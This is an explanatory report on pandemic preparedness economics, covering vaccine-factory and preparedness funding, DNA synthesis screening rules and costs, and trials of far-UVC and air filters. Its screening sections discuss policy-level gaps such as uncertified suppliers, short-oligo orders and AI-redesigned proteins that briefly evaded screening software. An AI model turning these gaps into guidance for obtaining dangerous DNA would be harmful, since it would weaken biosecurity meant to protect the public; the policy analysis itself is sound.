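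Estimates of the economic return on wastewater monitoring are rough. *Systematic Review and Meta‐Analysis of Emerging Viral Zoonotic Diseases, 2016–2026* lists a return of three to five dollars per dollar spent, based partly on savings from the American national system. That system mostly tests for known pathogens, so the figure is poor evidence of the return on metagenomic sequencing. A warning is also worth little if nobody acts on it, and the G20 High Level Independent Panel's *A Global Deal for Our Pandemic Age* (2021) notes that too many governments waited to see what would happen in early 2020.

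The 100 Days Mission is an international goal of having vaccines, treatments and accurate rapid tests ready within 100 days of scientists identifying a new virus. One way to meet this goal is to do most of the research beforehand. Roughly 25 families of viruses are known to cause disease in humans, and scientists could develop prototype vaccines against representatives of each, perhaps 100 in all. They would then adapt the closest prototype to the new virus. Platform vaccines such as mRNA make this easier because the production process stays largely the same when the target changes.

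Even if a vaccine were developed in 100 days, producing enough doses for the world could take much longer. Enough COVID-19 vaccine for 70% of the world was available only about two years after the disease was detected, and Glennerster and colleagues attribute most of the delay to scaling up production after approval. At the peak, the world made 580 million doses of mRNA vaccine a month. At that rate, making two doses each for 70% of the population would take over a year and a half. Fast development and factories built in advance are therefore worth much more together than either is alone.

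### The bill for the whole system

Preparedness requires laboratories, trained staff, disease reporting and emergency plans as well as vaccine factories. The G20 panel called for at least $15 billion a year in additional international funding for five years. It left out some spending that would also help in a pandemic, such as the $9 billion a year needed to contain antibiotic resistance, because that spending has continuous benefits in normal times. The panel also assumed much less manufacturing capacity than Glennerster and colleagues did.

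The panel argues for this spending by pointing out that a pandemic would cost governments 700 times the yearly international sum. That comparison isn't enough to justify the spending, because it leaves out both the chance of a pandemic and how much of the cost the money would prevent. A footnote in *A Global Deal* accounts for both. If preparedness halves the probability of a pandemic like COVID-19 and halves its cost when it comes, it averts 75% of the expected cost. Over 10 to 20 years, governments would then save 8 to 18 times the money spent.

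This calculation assumes, however, that the pandemic would otherwise happen within 10 or 20 years. At Madhav's estimate of a 2–3% chance per year, the probability is about 18–26% over ten years and 33–46% over twenty. Weighting the panel's ratios by these probabilities reduces the return to between three and five times the cost. At a 1% yearly chance, the return is about one and a half times the cost. If preparedness also averted only 25% of the pandemic's cost instead of 75%, the return would fall to about half of what was spent. The 75% is an assumption, and no study in the footnote supports it. The ratios cover only government budgets, so the lives saved could still justify the spending.

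WHO and the World Bank's *Analysis of Pandemic Preparedness and Response (PPR) architecture, financing needs, gaps* (2022) gives a more detailed cost estimate of $31.1 billion a year. Of this, $26.4 billion is for work within low- and middle-income countries, including $12.2 billion for surveillance and early warning, the largest item. After allowing for what governments and donors already spend or will probably spend, the gap in international funding is at least $10.5 billion a year.

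Low- and lower-middle-income countries need $16.2 billion of the total, but spend only an estimated $1.2 billion to $3.7 billion of their own money. Thorough preparation costs around $3 to $5 per person per year. Governments in low-income countries spend only about $10 per person on health in total, so they could hardly pay for it without cutting treatment for diseases that kill people every year. Some of the equipment would also help with those diseases, since a laboratory that can identify a new virus can also test for tuberculosis. That everyday benefit could be substantial, but WHO and the World Bank do not estimate its value.

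### Prevention at the animal source

Most of this spending helps after people have begun to fall ill. *The costs and benefits of primary prevention of zoonotic pandemics* (Bernstein, Ando and colleagues, 2022) argues for acting earlier by monitoring viruses in animals, managing the wildlife trade and reducing deforestation. Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Primary pandemic prevention costs 5% of lives lost every year* puts the cost at about $20 billion a year. Bernstein and colleagues expect new animal viruses to kill an average of 3.3 million people a year, and value these lives at between $350 billion and $21 trillion. At the lowest value, prevention would pay for itself if it averted about 6% of the deaths.

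Most of this figure comes from the 1918 influenza. Bernstein and colleagues acknowledge that without it, expected deaths fall from 3.3 million a year to 0.4 million. The lowest estimate of the value of the lives lost is then $40 billion, and prevention would have to avert half the deaths to pay for itself. *Natural Spillover Risk and Disease Outbreaks*, a 2025 critique, objects that the 1918 influenza struck before antibiotics, and that HIV, the second-largest killer in the data, should not count as an acute outbreak because it may have spread for decades before anyone recognised it. These are good reasons to discount the average, but excluding the worst pandemic of the last century altogether would be hard to defend.

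The separate estimate of $212 billion a year in lost income is less convincing. Bernstein and colleagues take 0.6% of world income, or $522 billion, as the average loss from a pandemic and multiply it by the number of outbreaks per year. But their 28 outbreaks since 1950 include Puumala virus, with about ten deaths, and La Crosse virus, with about 300. Outbreaks of that size could not credibly have cost the world $522 billion each.

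Reducing deforestation has a stronger case as a no-regret investment than the pandemic figures alone suggest, because it also stores carbon and protects wildlife, whether or not a pandemic occurs. But it is hard to estimate how much protecting a given area of forest reduces the chance that a virus reaches people, and the 6% and 50% thresholds are useful only with such an estimate.

### Do preparedness scores predict anything?

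All these estimates assume that money buys capacity and that capacity reduces deaths. COVID-19 seemed to contradict this. The Global Health Security Index, first published in 2019, scores countries out of 100 on their ability to prevent, detect and respond to epidemics. The United States came first and Britain second, and both then had very high death tolls. Abbey, Khalifa and colleagues (2020) found that the scores did not predict how well wealthy countries performed early in the pandemic (*The Global Health Security Index is not predictive of coronavirus pandemic responses among Organization for Economic Cooperation and Development countries*). The G20 panel reached a similar view of the index and of the Joint External Evaluations, in which outside experts assess a country's capacities.

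Comparisons of reported deaths are misleading, though, because countries with high scores tend to have older populations, who were much more likely to die of COVID-19, and tend to count deaths more completely. In *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19 excess mortality standardised for under-reporting and age structure*, Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023) tried to correct for both by comparing each country's estimated excess deaths with the number expected for its age structure. After they also adjusted for income, higher scores were associated with lower mortality.

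This only partly answers the objection. The result held with excess-death estimates from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation, a research centre in Seattle, but not with those from WHO or *The Economist*. One of the researchers, Jennifer Nuzzo, had helped lead work on the index. A correlation between countries also cannot show that raising a country's score would save lives, since well-prepared countries may also have more capable governments or more public trust.

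The dispute affects some estimates more than others. WHO and the World Bank estimated the cost of bringing countries up to benchmarks much like the ones in these assessments, so if the benchmarks measure the wrong things, the estimated $31.1 billion could buy less protection than it appears to. The case for vaccine factories depends on whether they work and get people vaccinated sooner, not on the scores.

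### Why so little of this happens

Funding has stayed far below these estimates. *The pandemic readiness fund is short on cash* (Gold, 2022) reported that the Pandemic Fund, which the World Bank hosts to help poorer countries prepare, had received $1.4 billion by October 2022. Pledges had reached $1.7 billion by July 2023 (WHO, 2023). Both figures are cumulative, while the $10.5 billion gap is annual. *Prevention of zoonotic spillover* adds that the fund appears to focus mainly on detecting and responding to human illness, and to give too little attention to stopping viruses from reaching people.

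American policy has since moved against most of these recommendations. In August 2025 the US health department announced it would wind down 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth almost $500 million, arguing that the vaccines protect poorly against respiratory infections such as COVID-19 and influenza. The projects funded vaccine development rather than standing factories, but the two depend on each other. In Glennerster and colleagues' model, there is a 15% chance that only an mRNA vaccine works against the next virus, so losing that option lowers the chance of having any vaccine from 80% to 65%. Production lines for other vaccines also take six months to switch to a new vaccine, compared with two months for mRNA lines.

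The United States also left WHO in January 2026, a year after giving notice. The G20 panel had wanted governments to give WHO about $1 billion a year more in compulsory contributions. WHO's remaining members adopted a Pandemic Agreement in May 2025, but they left the most contested part, how to share virus samples and the resulting vaccines, to an annex. No country could ratify the agreement until members had agreed on the annex.

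Spending may be low for several reasons. Manufacturers cannot collect most of the value they create. COVID-19 vaccines sold for $6 to $40, while Glennerster and colleagues cite an estimate that the capacity to produce one more course a year was worth $5,800 to society in early 2021. A company that expects political pressure to keep prices low in the next pandemic has little reason to maintain an idle factory for decades. Governments could pay for idle factories, but each may wait for others to do so, since a country with its own factories leaves more of the scarce supply for everyone else.

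A large country would gain even if it acted alone, so this waiting game can't be the whole explanation. Glennerster and colleagues estimate that a purely American programme would leave the United States $61 billion better off, or $183 per person, and a Brazilian one would leave Brazil $15 billion better off. The global programme would be worthwhile even if the estimate left out the value of lives saved, because it would also prevent losses of output and schooling.

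Timing probably explains more, since idle factories are as hard to justify as an unused stockpile of masks. By Glennerster and colleagues' figures, a pandemic large enough to use the factories has about a 1.5% chance of arriving each year, so the chance that none arrives in 25 years is roughly two-thirds. If the rental market turns out to be small, a budget office would see $5 billion a year spent on maintaining empty buildings. When demand for COVID-19 vaccines fell, owners reportedly began to shut down some existing mRNA capacity.

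## Is DNA synthesis screening worth its cost if AI never helps an attacker?

DNA synthesis screening means that a supplier checks what an order contains and who placed it before making the DNA. It can prevent only pandemics that begin when somebody obtains the genetic material for a dangerous pathogen from a supplier, whereas vaccine factories would help in a pandemic of any origin. Biologists routinely send a company a sequence as a text file and receive the DNA by post. Some viruses have genomes short enough for a laboratory to build from such pieces, as microbiologists showed with poliovirus in 2002. Screening has almost no benefit in an ordinary year, so its value without AI depends on how often people would attempt an attack using ordered DNA, how many attempts screening would stop, and what the checks cost.

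### How a supplier checks an order

The supplier's software first compares the order with a database of sequences of concern, which are stretches of DNA or RNA linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. Under the 2024 US framework, the software had to check every stretch of 200 nucleotides, the chemical letters of DNA (Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, 2025). Some programs also translate the DNA into the protein it encodes, because different DNA sequences can encode the same protein.

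A match with a screening database does not prove that an order is dangerous. Harmful microbes share many routine genes with harmless ones, so *Practical Questions for Securing Nucleic Acid Synthesis* recommends removing those genes from the databases to reduce false alarms. Suppliers have also lacked a common standard. According to *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), they used different databases because no government had specified in enough detail which sequences to screen for. Staff of Sentinel Bio, a charity that funds biosecurity work, wrote this strategy for the Institute for Progress, an American think tank.

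When the software flags an order, employees look into the customer. *Evaluating AI-assisted customer verification for synthetic nucleic acid screening* (Acelas, Palya and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual steps. Employees check that the customer works at the stated institution, that the email address belongs to it, and that neither the person nor the institution is on a sanctions list. They look for publications or patents that fit the order, and may ask for a biosafety approval or proof of a grant. A human reviewer then decides whether to ship the order, refuse it or ask for more information.

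The US health department's guidance, ASPR's *synthetic nucleic acid screening*, also recommends that everyone involved keep records of transfers of sequences of concern. These records can help investigators trace misused DNA to its buyer, and make it possible to notice when a customer refused by one company tries another.

Benchtop synthesizers complicate this arrangement because they print DNA inside the customer's own laboratory, where no supplier sees the orders. The machine itself has to check each sequence, normally by contacting a screening service. Few laboratories have a benchtop synthesizer today, but the machines are improving and will probably make longer sequences in future. Cryptographic methods can allow screening even without an internet connection, and IFP argues that building in such controls now would be far easier than refitting thousands of machines later. Yet Monrad,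 Janika and Tessa (2026) say in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* that they know of nobody working on the problem full-time.

### The price of a check

Comparing sequences is cheap and fast. The free system described in *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* returns a decision faster than most web pages load. Acelas and colleagues cite an average cost of £0.10 per gene-length order for the sequence check and £0.95 for the customer check. Together, the checks cost £1.05 (about $1.40), or 0.7% to 2% of the order's typical price of $70 to $210.

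Nearly all the expense comes from the few orders that need human review. Checking the customer costs £73 per flagged order, so an average screening cost of £0.95 per order implies that suppliers flag at most 1.3% of orders. *Practical Questions* gives a higher rate, about 5%, and says that one flag can take several hours to review. At that rate and £73 per check, screening would cost about £3.75 per order on average, or up to 7% of the price of a cheap order. Most customers would still get their DNA with hardly any delay, but a few would wait much longer.

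AI may reduce the cost of reviewing customers. Acelas and colleagues gave 41 customer profiles to two human experts and to several language models with web search. The humans took 15.6 minutes and cost $14.04 per customer. The best model, with a person reviewing its report, took 2.5 minutes and cost $1.18, and its decisions about what to flag were about as accurate (90% against 89%). These figures cover only the first stage of the review and exclude any later correspondence with the customer, which may be why they are so far below £73. In a separate test with one fabricated customer, 8 of 10 model configurations accepted a false institution as genuine.

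Suppliers have mixed views of the burden. In interviews reported in *Screening State of Play*, three companies with their own databases did not find screening too costly. Most other established members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group whose members screen voluntarily, said the cost was noticeable, but many considered it reasonable. The relative burden may grow because the price of synthetic DNA has fallen faster than the cost of expert staff, as commenters on the American guidance pointed out in *Enhancing Gene Synthesis Security*.

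### What tests have found

Researchers have tested suppliers by placing orders that good screening should stop. In the best-known audit, they requested fragments of the 1918 influenza virus, and many suppliers shipped them without adequate screening. Other specialists disputed the method, but IFP's strategy reports that several unpublished studies support the general finding that screening across the industry is too weak to stop a determined attacker. The strategy's writers worked on one of these studies and reviewed two others. Keeping the details secret avoids advertising the gaps, but it prevents outsiders from checking the claim.

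A Microsoft-led study in *Science* in October 2025 used AI to redesign proteins of concern and ran the resulting sequences through suppliers' screening software. Some evaded detection before the software was fixed. Screening companies had distributed fixes by the time the paper appeared, according to Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable*. A missed sequence is not necessarily a working weapon. When researchers made a few harmless proteins redesigned in a similar way, the proteins did not reliably keep their function.

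The audit matters more than the *Science* study for judging what screening is worth without AI. An attacker without AI would probably want the DNA of a known pathogen, which ordinary databases should recognise. If many suppliers don't check for it, better software at the others will not help much.

### The rules as they stand

DNA synthesis screening in the United States was voluntary for most of its history. The health department issued its first guidance in 2010, and the 2024 framework required federally funded researchers to buy only from suppliers that said they screened. President Trump ordered a replacement in May 2025. The White House issued it 15 months late, on 5 November 2026, as NSTM-6, the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening.

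NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes a policy that requires anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research to buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesizers from certified suppliers. These suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. They must also check who their customers are, report flagged orders to the authorities and keep records for at least eight years. New benchtop synthesizers must block any job that a verified screener has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

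An institution that breaks the rules can lose its funding immediately and be ineligible for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. NIST will run its own tests of suppliers and screening software, whereas the 2024 framework relied on suppliers' own statements.

But the policy doesn't cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. They do an estimated quarter of American research on human pathogens, according to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*. Attackers are unlikely to buy DNA with a federal grant, so the policy will stop them mainly if suppliers apply the same checks to all their customers. Many may do so for convenience, but no rule requires it, and a company with only private customers has little reason to pay for screening.

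*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) relays interviews with *Science* in which several biosecurity experts welcomed the policy but pointed to other gaps. Kevin Esvelt of MIT worried about orders shorter than 50 nucleotides, which the policy does not cover. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins noted that its rules for benchtop machines apply only to new ones, and that it encourages manufacturers to take back old machines but does not require them to. Drew Endy of Stanford doubted that NIST would have the money to do so much work so quickly.

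Only Congress can close the gap for private buyers across the country, and bipartisan bills are before both chambers. S. 3741, which Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced in January 2026, would direct the Commerce Department to require all gene synthesis providers to screen orders and customers. NTI wants Congress to combine it with the House bill, H.R. 10197, and pass the result early in 2027. Both bills lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027, so their sponsors would have to introduce them again. In June 2026, scientists and technology executives asked for mandatory screening in GEN's *Open Letter* (2026).

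The table sets these efforts beside those elsewhere, drawing mainly on Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*.

| Place | Measure | What it would do | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | NSTM-6 | Bind federally funded buyers and their suppliers | Full effect in October 2027 |
| United States | S. 3741 and H.R. 10197 | Extend screening beyond federally funded buyers | Pending in November 2026 |
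| California | AB 1864 | Require screening by suppliers and equipment makers | Introduced in February 2026 |
| European Union | Biotech Act | Bind all companies that make or sell synthetic DNA there; fines of up to 5% of global revenue | Proposal; adoption expected in 2027 |
| United Kingdom | Screening guidance, 2024 | Advise suppliers and customers | Voluntary; the government has called mandatory screening a priority |
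| New Zealand | Gene Technology Bill | Require screening, with details left to regulators | Stalled over its provisions on genetic modification |

### Can an attacker simply go elsewhere?

Sceptics of national rules object that an attacker can order from a country without them. Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues (2026), in *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening*, count more than 700 known providers of synthetic DNA and RNA worldwide. Only a small fraction publicly show that they screen. IFP counts about 200 providers that make gene-length DNA, with 33% in China, 25% in the United States and 11% in the European Union. China has no national screening policy, although some of its largest providers belong to the industry consortium.

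Sentinel Bio's strategy replies that screening can work without covering every supplier, provided an attacker cannot tell which ones screen. It sets four targets for 2030:

- More than 80% of companies that sell synthetic DNA or benchtop machines screen both orders and customers.
- Attackers cannot easily identify the companies that don't.
- Legitimate customers can still obtain DNA cheaply and easily.
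- In realistic tests, 90% of suppliers correctly identify sequences of concern.

The 80% target comes partly from a model of an attacker who tries one supplier after another. A simplified version shows why coverage matters. Suppose a share c of suppliers screen, a screening supplier catches a dangerous order with probability e, and each refusal ends the attempt with probability q, because the attacker gives up or the police intervene. An attacker who chooses suppliers at random eventually obtains the DNA with probability:

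**P = (1 − ce) / [1 − ce(1 − q)]**

If e is 90% and q is 50%, raising coverage from 10% to 20% reduces the attacker's chance of success only from 95% to 90%. The chance falls to 71% at 50% coverage and 44% at 80%. If refusals never lead to an arrest or discourage anyone (q = 0), the attacker can keep trying and will always succeed unless screening is perfect. Reporting suspicious customers is therefore as important as refusing their orders. If the attacker can identify a supplier that doesn't screen, the formula no longer applies and coverage provides almost no protection.

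IFP supports its argument with the example of LoJack, a hidden car tracker. Car theft fell sharply in American cities that introduced it, though fewer than 2% of cars had one. The example applies less well to DNA synthesis, because a professional thief steals many cars and will eventually take one with a tracker, whereas someone planning a biological attack may need only a few successful orders. And in IFP's own model, screening by a small share of suppliers achieves almost nothing.

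American rules can reach some foreign suppliers through their customers. Mehta and Hopkins estimate that the United States buys 30–40% of the world's synthetic DNA, and suppliers anywhere must follow NSTM-6 to sell to federally funded American researchers. IFP mentions a German company that adopted a better screening tool because customers wanted to remain eligible for American grants. But mandates in the United States and the European Union would directly cover only 36% of gene-length suppliers. Adding China would raise this to 69%, still short of the target unless suppliers elsewhere screen voluntarily. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* therefore suggests that the two governments discuss screening in their AI talks.

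NSTM-6 may also make it easier for attackers to identify uncertified suppliers. Federally funded researchers need to know which suppliers are certified, and a public list would give attackers the same information. A law covering every American supplier would avoid most of this problem.

Technology could also weaken the strategy. Monrad and colleagues report that gene-length screening is no longer enough by itself because new methods can assemble genomes from short pieces. Up to five times as many companies make short pieces as make gene-length DNA, and a short piece gives a screener less information about its purpose. Monrad and colleagues remain optimistic, but say they would give screening a lower priority if it became less robust than they had hoped.

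### Who bears the burden

When screening is voluntary, companies that screen pay staff, delay some orders and turn away some revenue, while a less careful competitor can win the same customer. In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Gammack says this is why synthetic DNA companies, including his own, want the government to regulate them.

Companies' support for a rule doesn't show that the rule is good, since large suppliers can afford compliance more easily than small ones and may gain if it drives small ones out. Franz, Hovde and Weathers (2026) reply in *Competitive Compliance* that free screening tools have greatly reduced the cost of compliance, and that a uniform standard removes the advantage of skipping the checks. This is convincing for sequence comparison, but less so for customer review, which still requires trained people. A small company with a dozen flagged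 orders a month can't spread the cost of those people over many reviews.

Researchers also bear some of the burden. Esvelt expects NSTM-6 to create a lot of work for university biosafety officers, and the threat of institution-wide penalties may make them too cautious. Acelas and colleagues warn that when customer checks depend on public records, students, new companies and researchers in poorer countries may face longer reviews because they have published less. Suppliers could reduce repeated checks by accepting a shared credential that a researcher earns once.

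### The break-even sum

Advocates of mandatory screening often cite a British estimate that each £1 spent prevents £3.50 in pandemic damage, a net benefit of £150 million a year over 20 years. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, published the analysis in December 2025, and the science ministry invited the think tank to present it, according to Parallel Parliament's *Genetics* (2026).

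The two figures imply that screening costs about £60 million a year and yields £210 million in benefits. At £1.05 per order, £60 million would pay for 57 million orders a year, which seems far too many for Britain, so the analysis presumably counts other costs, such as enforcement or delays to research. The estimate of £3.50 in benefits per pound spent also doesn't separate attacks that AI would make possible from those that could happen without it, so it can't tell us what screening is worth if AI never helps an attacker.

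A similar study, RAND Europe's *Cost–benefit analysis for synthetic nucleic acid screening in the European Union*, compares voluntary guidance, conditions on EU funding, and mandatory rules over ten years. IFP cites this study and the British analysis as evidence that the benefits of screening vastly outweigh the costs. RAND Europe discloses that Sentinel Bio helped pay for the study, so the evidence comes from a fairly small group of organisations.

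A separate calculation can leave AI out. Britain produces about 3% of the world's output, so scaling up its implied cost gives very roughly $2.5 billion a year worldwide. The true cost may be much lower, since the checks themselves are cheap. On the benefit side, COVID-19 cost about $23.8 trillion in lost output and future earnings, by the figures Glennerster and colleagues used for vaccine factories. If an attack caused the same loss, and deaths are left out, screening would break even if attacks that would succeed without it came at least this often:

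| Worldwide cost per year | Screening stops 10% of attacks | Screening stops 40% of attacks |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | Once in 24,000 years | Once in 95,000 years |
| $500 million | Once in 4,800 years | Once in 19,000 years |
| $2.5 billion | Once in 950 years | Once in 3,800 years |

In the simplified model, raising coverage from 40% to 50% would stop about 9% of the attacks that now succeed, and raising it from 40% to 80% would stop about 44%. The columns therefore roughly match a modest extension of screening and Sentinel Bio's target.

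These thresholds are low, but it is hard to know whether the real risk exceeds them. No one is known to have used synthetic DNA to build a biological weapon. But only 24 years have passed since the poliovirus experiment, and if attacks came once a century, there would still be a 79% chance of seeing none in that time. That is too short a period to tell a rate of once in 100 years from once in 10,000. If a pandemic-scale attack without AI would come once in 1,000 years, screening is worth its cost in nearly every case in the table, but at once in 50,000 years it is worth it only if it is both cheap and effective.

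Preventing smaller attacks is not enough to justify the cost of screening. The anthrax letters of 2001 infected 22 people and killed five, and the cleanup cost over $200 million. To justify $500 million a year, screening would have to stop two or three attacks of that size annually. It would not have stopped the anthrax letters, which contained bacteria grown from an existing strain. Human review may also catch a careless order from a researcher who lacks the facilities to handle a dangerous sequence safely, but this benefit is probably small.

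Screening is therefore a reasonable investment even if AI never helps an attacker, but a much less certain one than vaccine factories, whose value is based on past pandemics. The risk from unaided attackers may be growing. The materials to build a poliovirus genome cost $300,000 in 2002 and would cost less than $1,000 today, although the work still takes skill. Gronvall supports screening as one measure among many, but would put more money into vaccines and hospital preparedness, which help whether a pandemic is natural or deliberate.

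## What would far-UVC light and cleaner indoor air be worth in an ordinary year?

Cleaner indoor air could help every winter, whereas DNA screening yields almost nothing in a year without an attack. Adults have two to four respiratory infections a year and children four to eight, according to *Reduction of acute respiratory infections in day-care by non-pharmaceutical interventions*, and infections of all kinds cause about half of sick leave. If cleaner air prevented even a tenth of respiratory infections, the savings might pay for equipment that would also slow a pandemic. Laboratory tests suggest that filters and ultraviolet light can prevent far more than a tenth, but trials that count sick people have found much smaller effects, and most could not rule out zero effect.

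### How ultraviolet light cleans air

Germicidal lamps have existed since the 1930s. The older type emits light at 254 nanometres, which damages a microbe's genetic material so it can no longer reproduce. This light can also burn skin and eyes, so installers aim it across the room above people's heads. As *Decreased Respiratory-Related Absenteeism among Preschool Students* explains, warm air rises into the beam and circulates back down.

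Far-UVC lamps, which mostly use krypton chloride gas, emit light at about 222 nanometres. Proteins absorb this light much more strongly than light at 254 nanometres. A virus is about a tenth of a micrometre across, so the light still passes through it and damages its proteins and genetic material. Human skin has an outer layer of dead cells many micrometres thick, which absorbs most of the light before it reaches living cells. Tears and the outermost cells of the cornea give the eye similar protection. Far-UVC can therefore shine on a whole room while people are in it, including the air between two people who are talking, which upper-room lamps and filters largely miss.

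### Comparing the methods

Engineers compare these methods in equivalent air changes per hour, the rate of fresh-air supply that would remove infectious particles equally fast. In a well-mixed room, one air change per hour removes 63% of the particles in an hour, because the incoming air mixes with the old air instead of pushing it out. For ultraviolet light, the rate is:

**Equivalent air changes per hour = 3.6 × k × E**

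E is the average intensity of the light in microwatts per square centimetre, and k is how easily the light inactivates a particular microbe, in square centimetres per millijoule. For a microbe with a k of 5, light with an average intensity of 1 would provide 18 equivalent air changes per hour.

Real rooms often get much less clean air than their designers intended. The review *Interventions used to reduce infectious aerosol concentrations in hospitals* describes a South Korean ward that was supposed to have six air changes an hour but had 1.44. *Air Purifier Intervention for Respiratory Viral Exposure in Elementary Schools* (Sun, Haghnazari and colleagues, 2025) reports a median of 3.3 air changes an hour in American classrooms. The table compares these rates with those of air-cleaning equipment. The far-UVC figures come from experiments cited in *The potential effectiveness of far-UVC (222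 nm) in preventing infections* (Kristensen, Mogensen and colleagues, 2026).

| Method | Equivalent air changes per hour | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Ventilation in American classrooms | 3.3 | Measured median |
| Four HEPA filter units in one of those classrooms | 2.9 more | Airflow divided by room volume |
| Two air cleaners in a hospital room | About 50 in total | 99% of test smoke cleared in 5.5 minutes |
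| Upper-room ultraviolet light | Roughly 10–20 | Common engineering estimate; depends on mixing |
| Far-UVC on airborne bacteria | 35–184 | Light intensity of 0.1–2.7 |
| Far-UVC on a virus in an occupied space | 1,480 | Light intensity of 0.82 |

(HEPA stands for high-efficiency particulate air, a grade of filter that traps nearly all fine particles.)

The far-UVC results are impressive but inconsistent. Per unit of light, the figure of 1,480 implies about 26 times as much inactivation as the figure of 184. Microbes differ in their sensitivity to far-UVC, and methods of measuring that sensitivity also differ, so neither figure reliably predicts how well a lamp would inactivate the next influenza virus.

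### From clean air to fewer infections

The Wells-Riley equation, which researchers developed to study measles, relates the supply of clean air to the risk of infection:

**P = 1 − e^(−Iqpt/Q)**

P is the probability that a person in the room becomes infected, I is the number of infectious people, q is the rate at which each gives off infectious doses, p is the volume of air a person breathes per hour, t is the time spent in the room, and Q is the volume of clean air supplied per hour. An infectious dose is the amount that would infect 63% of the people who inhaled it.

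Suppose the risk is 20% in a room with two equivalent air changes per hour. The exponent is then −0.223, since 1 − e^(−0.223) = 0.20. Raising the rate to eight air changes divides the exponent by four, to −0.056, and the risk falls to 5.4%. At 32 air changes the risk is 1.4%, and at 184 it is 0.2%. Most of the benefit comes from the first few air changes, so a lamp that provides hundreds is only slightly better than one that provides 30.

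The equation assumes that the air is well mixed and that people catch the infection only by breathing it in. If half of the exposure came from touch or close-range coughs, which extra clean air would not affect, going from two to eight air changes would reduce the risk only from 20% to 13%. Even a perfect air cleaner would leave a risk of 10.6%.

### Trials that count sick people

The largest recent trial found no clear benefit from air filters. *High-Efficiency Particulate Air Filters to Prevent Winter Respiratory Infections in Care Homes* (Hay, Brierley and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned 95 English care homes to receive HEPA filters or continue as usual, of which 91 completed it. Residents with filters in their bedrooms and communal rooms had 0.99 respiratory infections per winter, compared with 1.04 in the other homes. After adjustment, the infection rate was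 8% lower with filters, with a 95% confidence interval from 36% lower to 33% higher.

One possible reason is that the filters supplied too little clean air. Staff ran the bedroom units at 60 cubic metres an hour to keep them quiet, about two air changes an hour in a 30-cubic-metre room. In CIDRAP's *Can air purifiers prevent flu and COVID-19 in nursing homes?*, Joseph Allen of Harvard also objected that it was unclear how often the filters were on. Staff reported that the typical unit was in use on 97% of days, but the researchers made no visits to check and did not measure air quality. COVID-19 precautions are a less convincing explanation, because 65% of the data came from the third winter, when most precautions had ended.

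An Australian trial used stronger filtration and had a more promising result. Abdul Khadar, Sim and colleagues (2024), in *Air Purifiers and Acute Respiratory Infections in Residential Aged Care*, gave 135 residents bedroom air purifiers that provided at least eight air changes an hour, or three in sleep mode. Each purifier had a HEPA filter for only half the trial, and neither the residents nor the researcher recording infections knew which half. About 25% of residents became ill with the filter and 34% without it, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The difference was significant among people who completed the trial, but most of those who dropped out had died, so the result for everyone is more reliable.

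Ultraviolet light has had similarly modest results. *Germicidal UV Light and Incidence of Acute Respiratory Infection in Long-Term Care* (Shoubridge, Brass and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in four Australian care homes, which switched conventional ultraviolet units in corridors, lobbies and dining rooms on and off in six-week periods. The infection rate was 9% lower with the units on, with a confidence interval from 23% lower to 9% higher. An analysis of cumulative infections found a statistically significant reduction of 12%, but the researchers added it after the pandemic had forced them to extend the trial. One early outbreak can also affect a cumulative total for the rest of the study, so the low p-value is weaker evidence than it would normally be.

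The far-UVC trial by Kristensen and colleagues reported the largest effect but had the weakest design. In a Danish care home with lamps only in common rooms, residents had 88% fewer infections that needed hospital treatment than residents of ten homes without lamps. In another home, which also had lamps in bedrooms, the reduction was only 31% and not statistically significant, even though more light should not have less effect. With one home in each lamp group and no random assignment, differences between the homes could explain both results. The home with the better result had younger residents and cleaned its common rooms daily, while the other cleaned them weekly. The infections also included urinary tract infections, which clean air is unlikely to prevent, and at least one researcher was affiliated with the lamp manufacturer.

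Studies in schools provide even less evidence about infections. Sun and colleagues compared HEPA filters with sham units in 200 American classrooms, but measured viruses in the air, not illnesses. The estimated odds of high virus exposure fell by half, about what one might hope for when clean air nearly doubles, but the interval ran from a 92% reduction to a threefold increase. *Air Cleaners and Respiratory Infections in Schools* reported 13 absences for respiratory infections with air cleaners and 22 without in two Swiss classes. That trial had only 38 students, and its estimated 27% reduction in risk was also compatible with no effect.

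### Infections caught somewhere else

Cleaning a room cannot prevent infections that people catch elsewhere. Shoubridge and colleagues did not treat bedrooms, and residents and staff moved freely between areas with and without working lamps. Abdul Khadar and colleagues treated only bedrooms, so residents could catch infections in the dining room. Students can catch infections from their families at home. The overall reduction in a trial is roughly the share of infections caught through the air in treated rooms, multiplied by the fraction of those that the equipment prevents. If the equipment prevented 75% of such infections and they made up 12% of the total, the overall reduction would be 9%.

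Results should then be better where most exposure happens in one room. *Risk mitigation of shared room ventilation and filtration on SARS-CoV-2 transmission* examined hospital patients exposed to COVID-19 in a shared room. Each extra air change per hour was associated with 12% lower odds of infection. If that pattern held, six more per hour would reduce the odds by about 54%. The study was observational, so better-ventilated rooms may have differed in other ways.

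The trials in English and Australian care homes were large enough to detect a reduction of about half, but not one of 10%, which takes roughly 40 times as much data. A French trial described by Cornille, Luneau and colleagues (2026), in *Efficacy of ultraviolet germicidal irradiation (UVGI) devices*, has the same limitation. It put 848 ultraviolet units in 12 nursing homes and was due to finish in April 2026. Hidden filters block the light in some homes, which should at least remove bias from staff expectations. *Preventing Respiratory Viral Illness Invisibly (PRiVII)* describes a similar blinded trial of far-UVC, with placebo lamps and three years of infection data. It would be a much better test of far-UVC than the Danish comparison.

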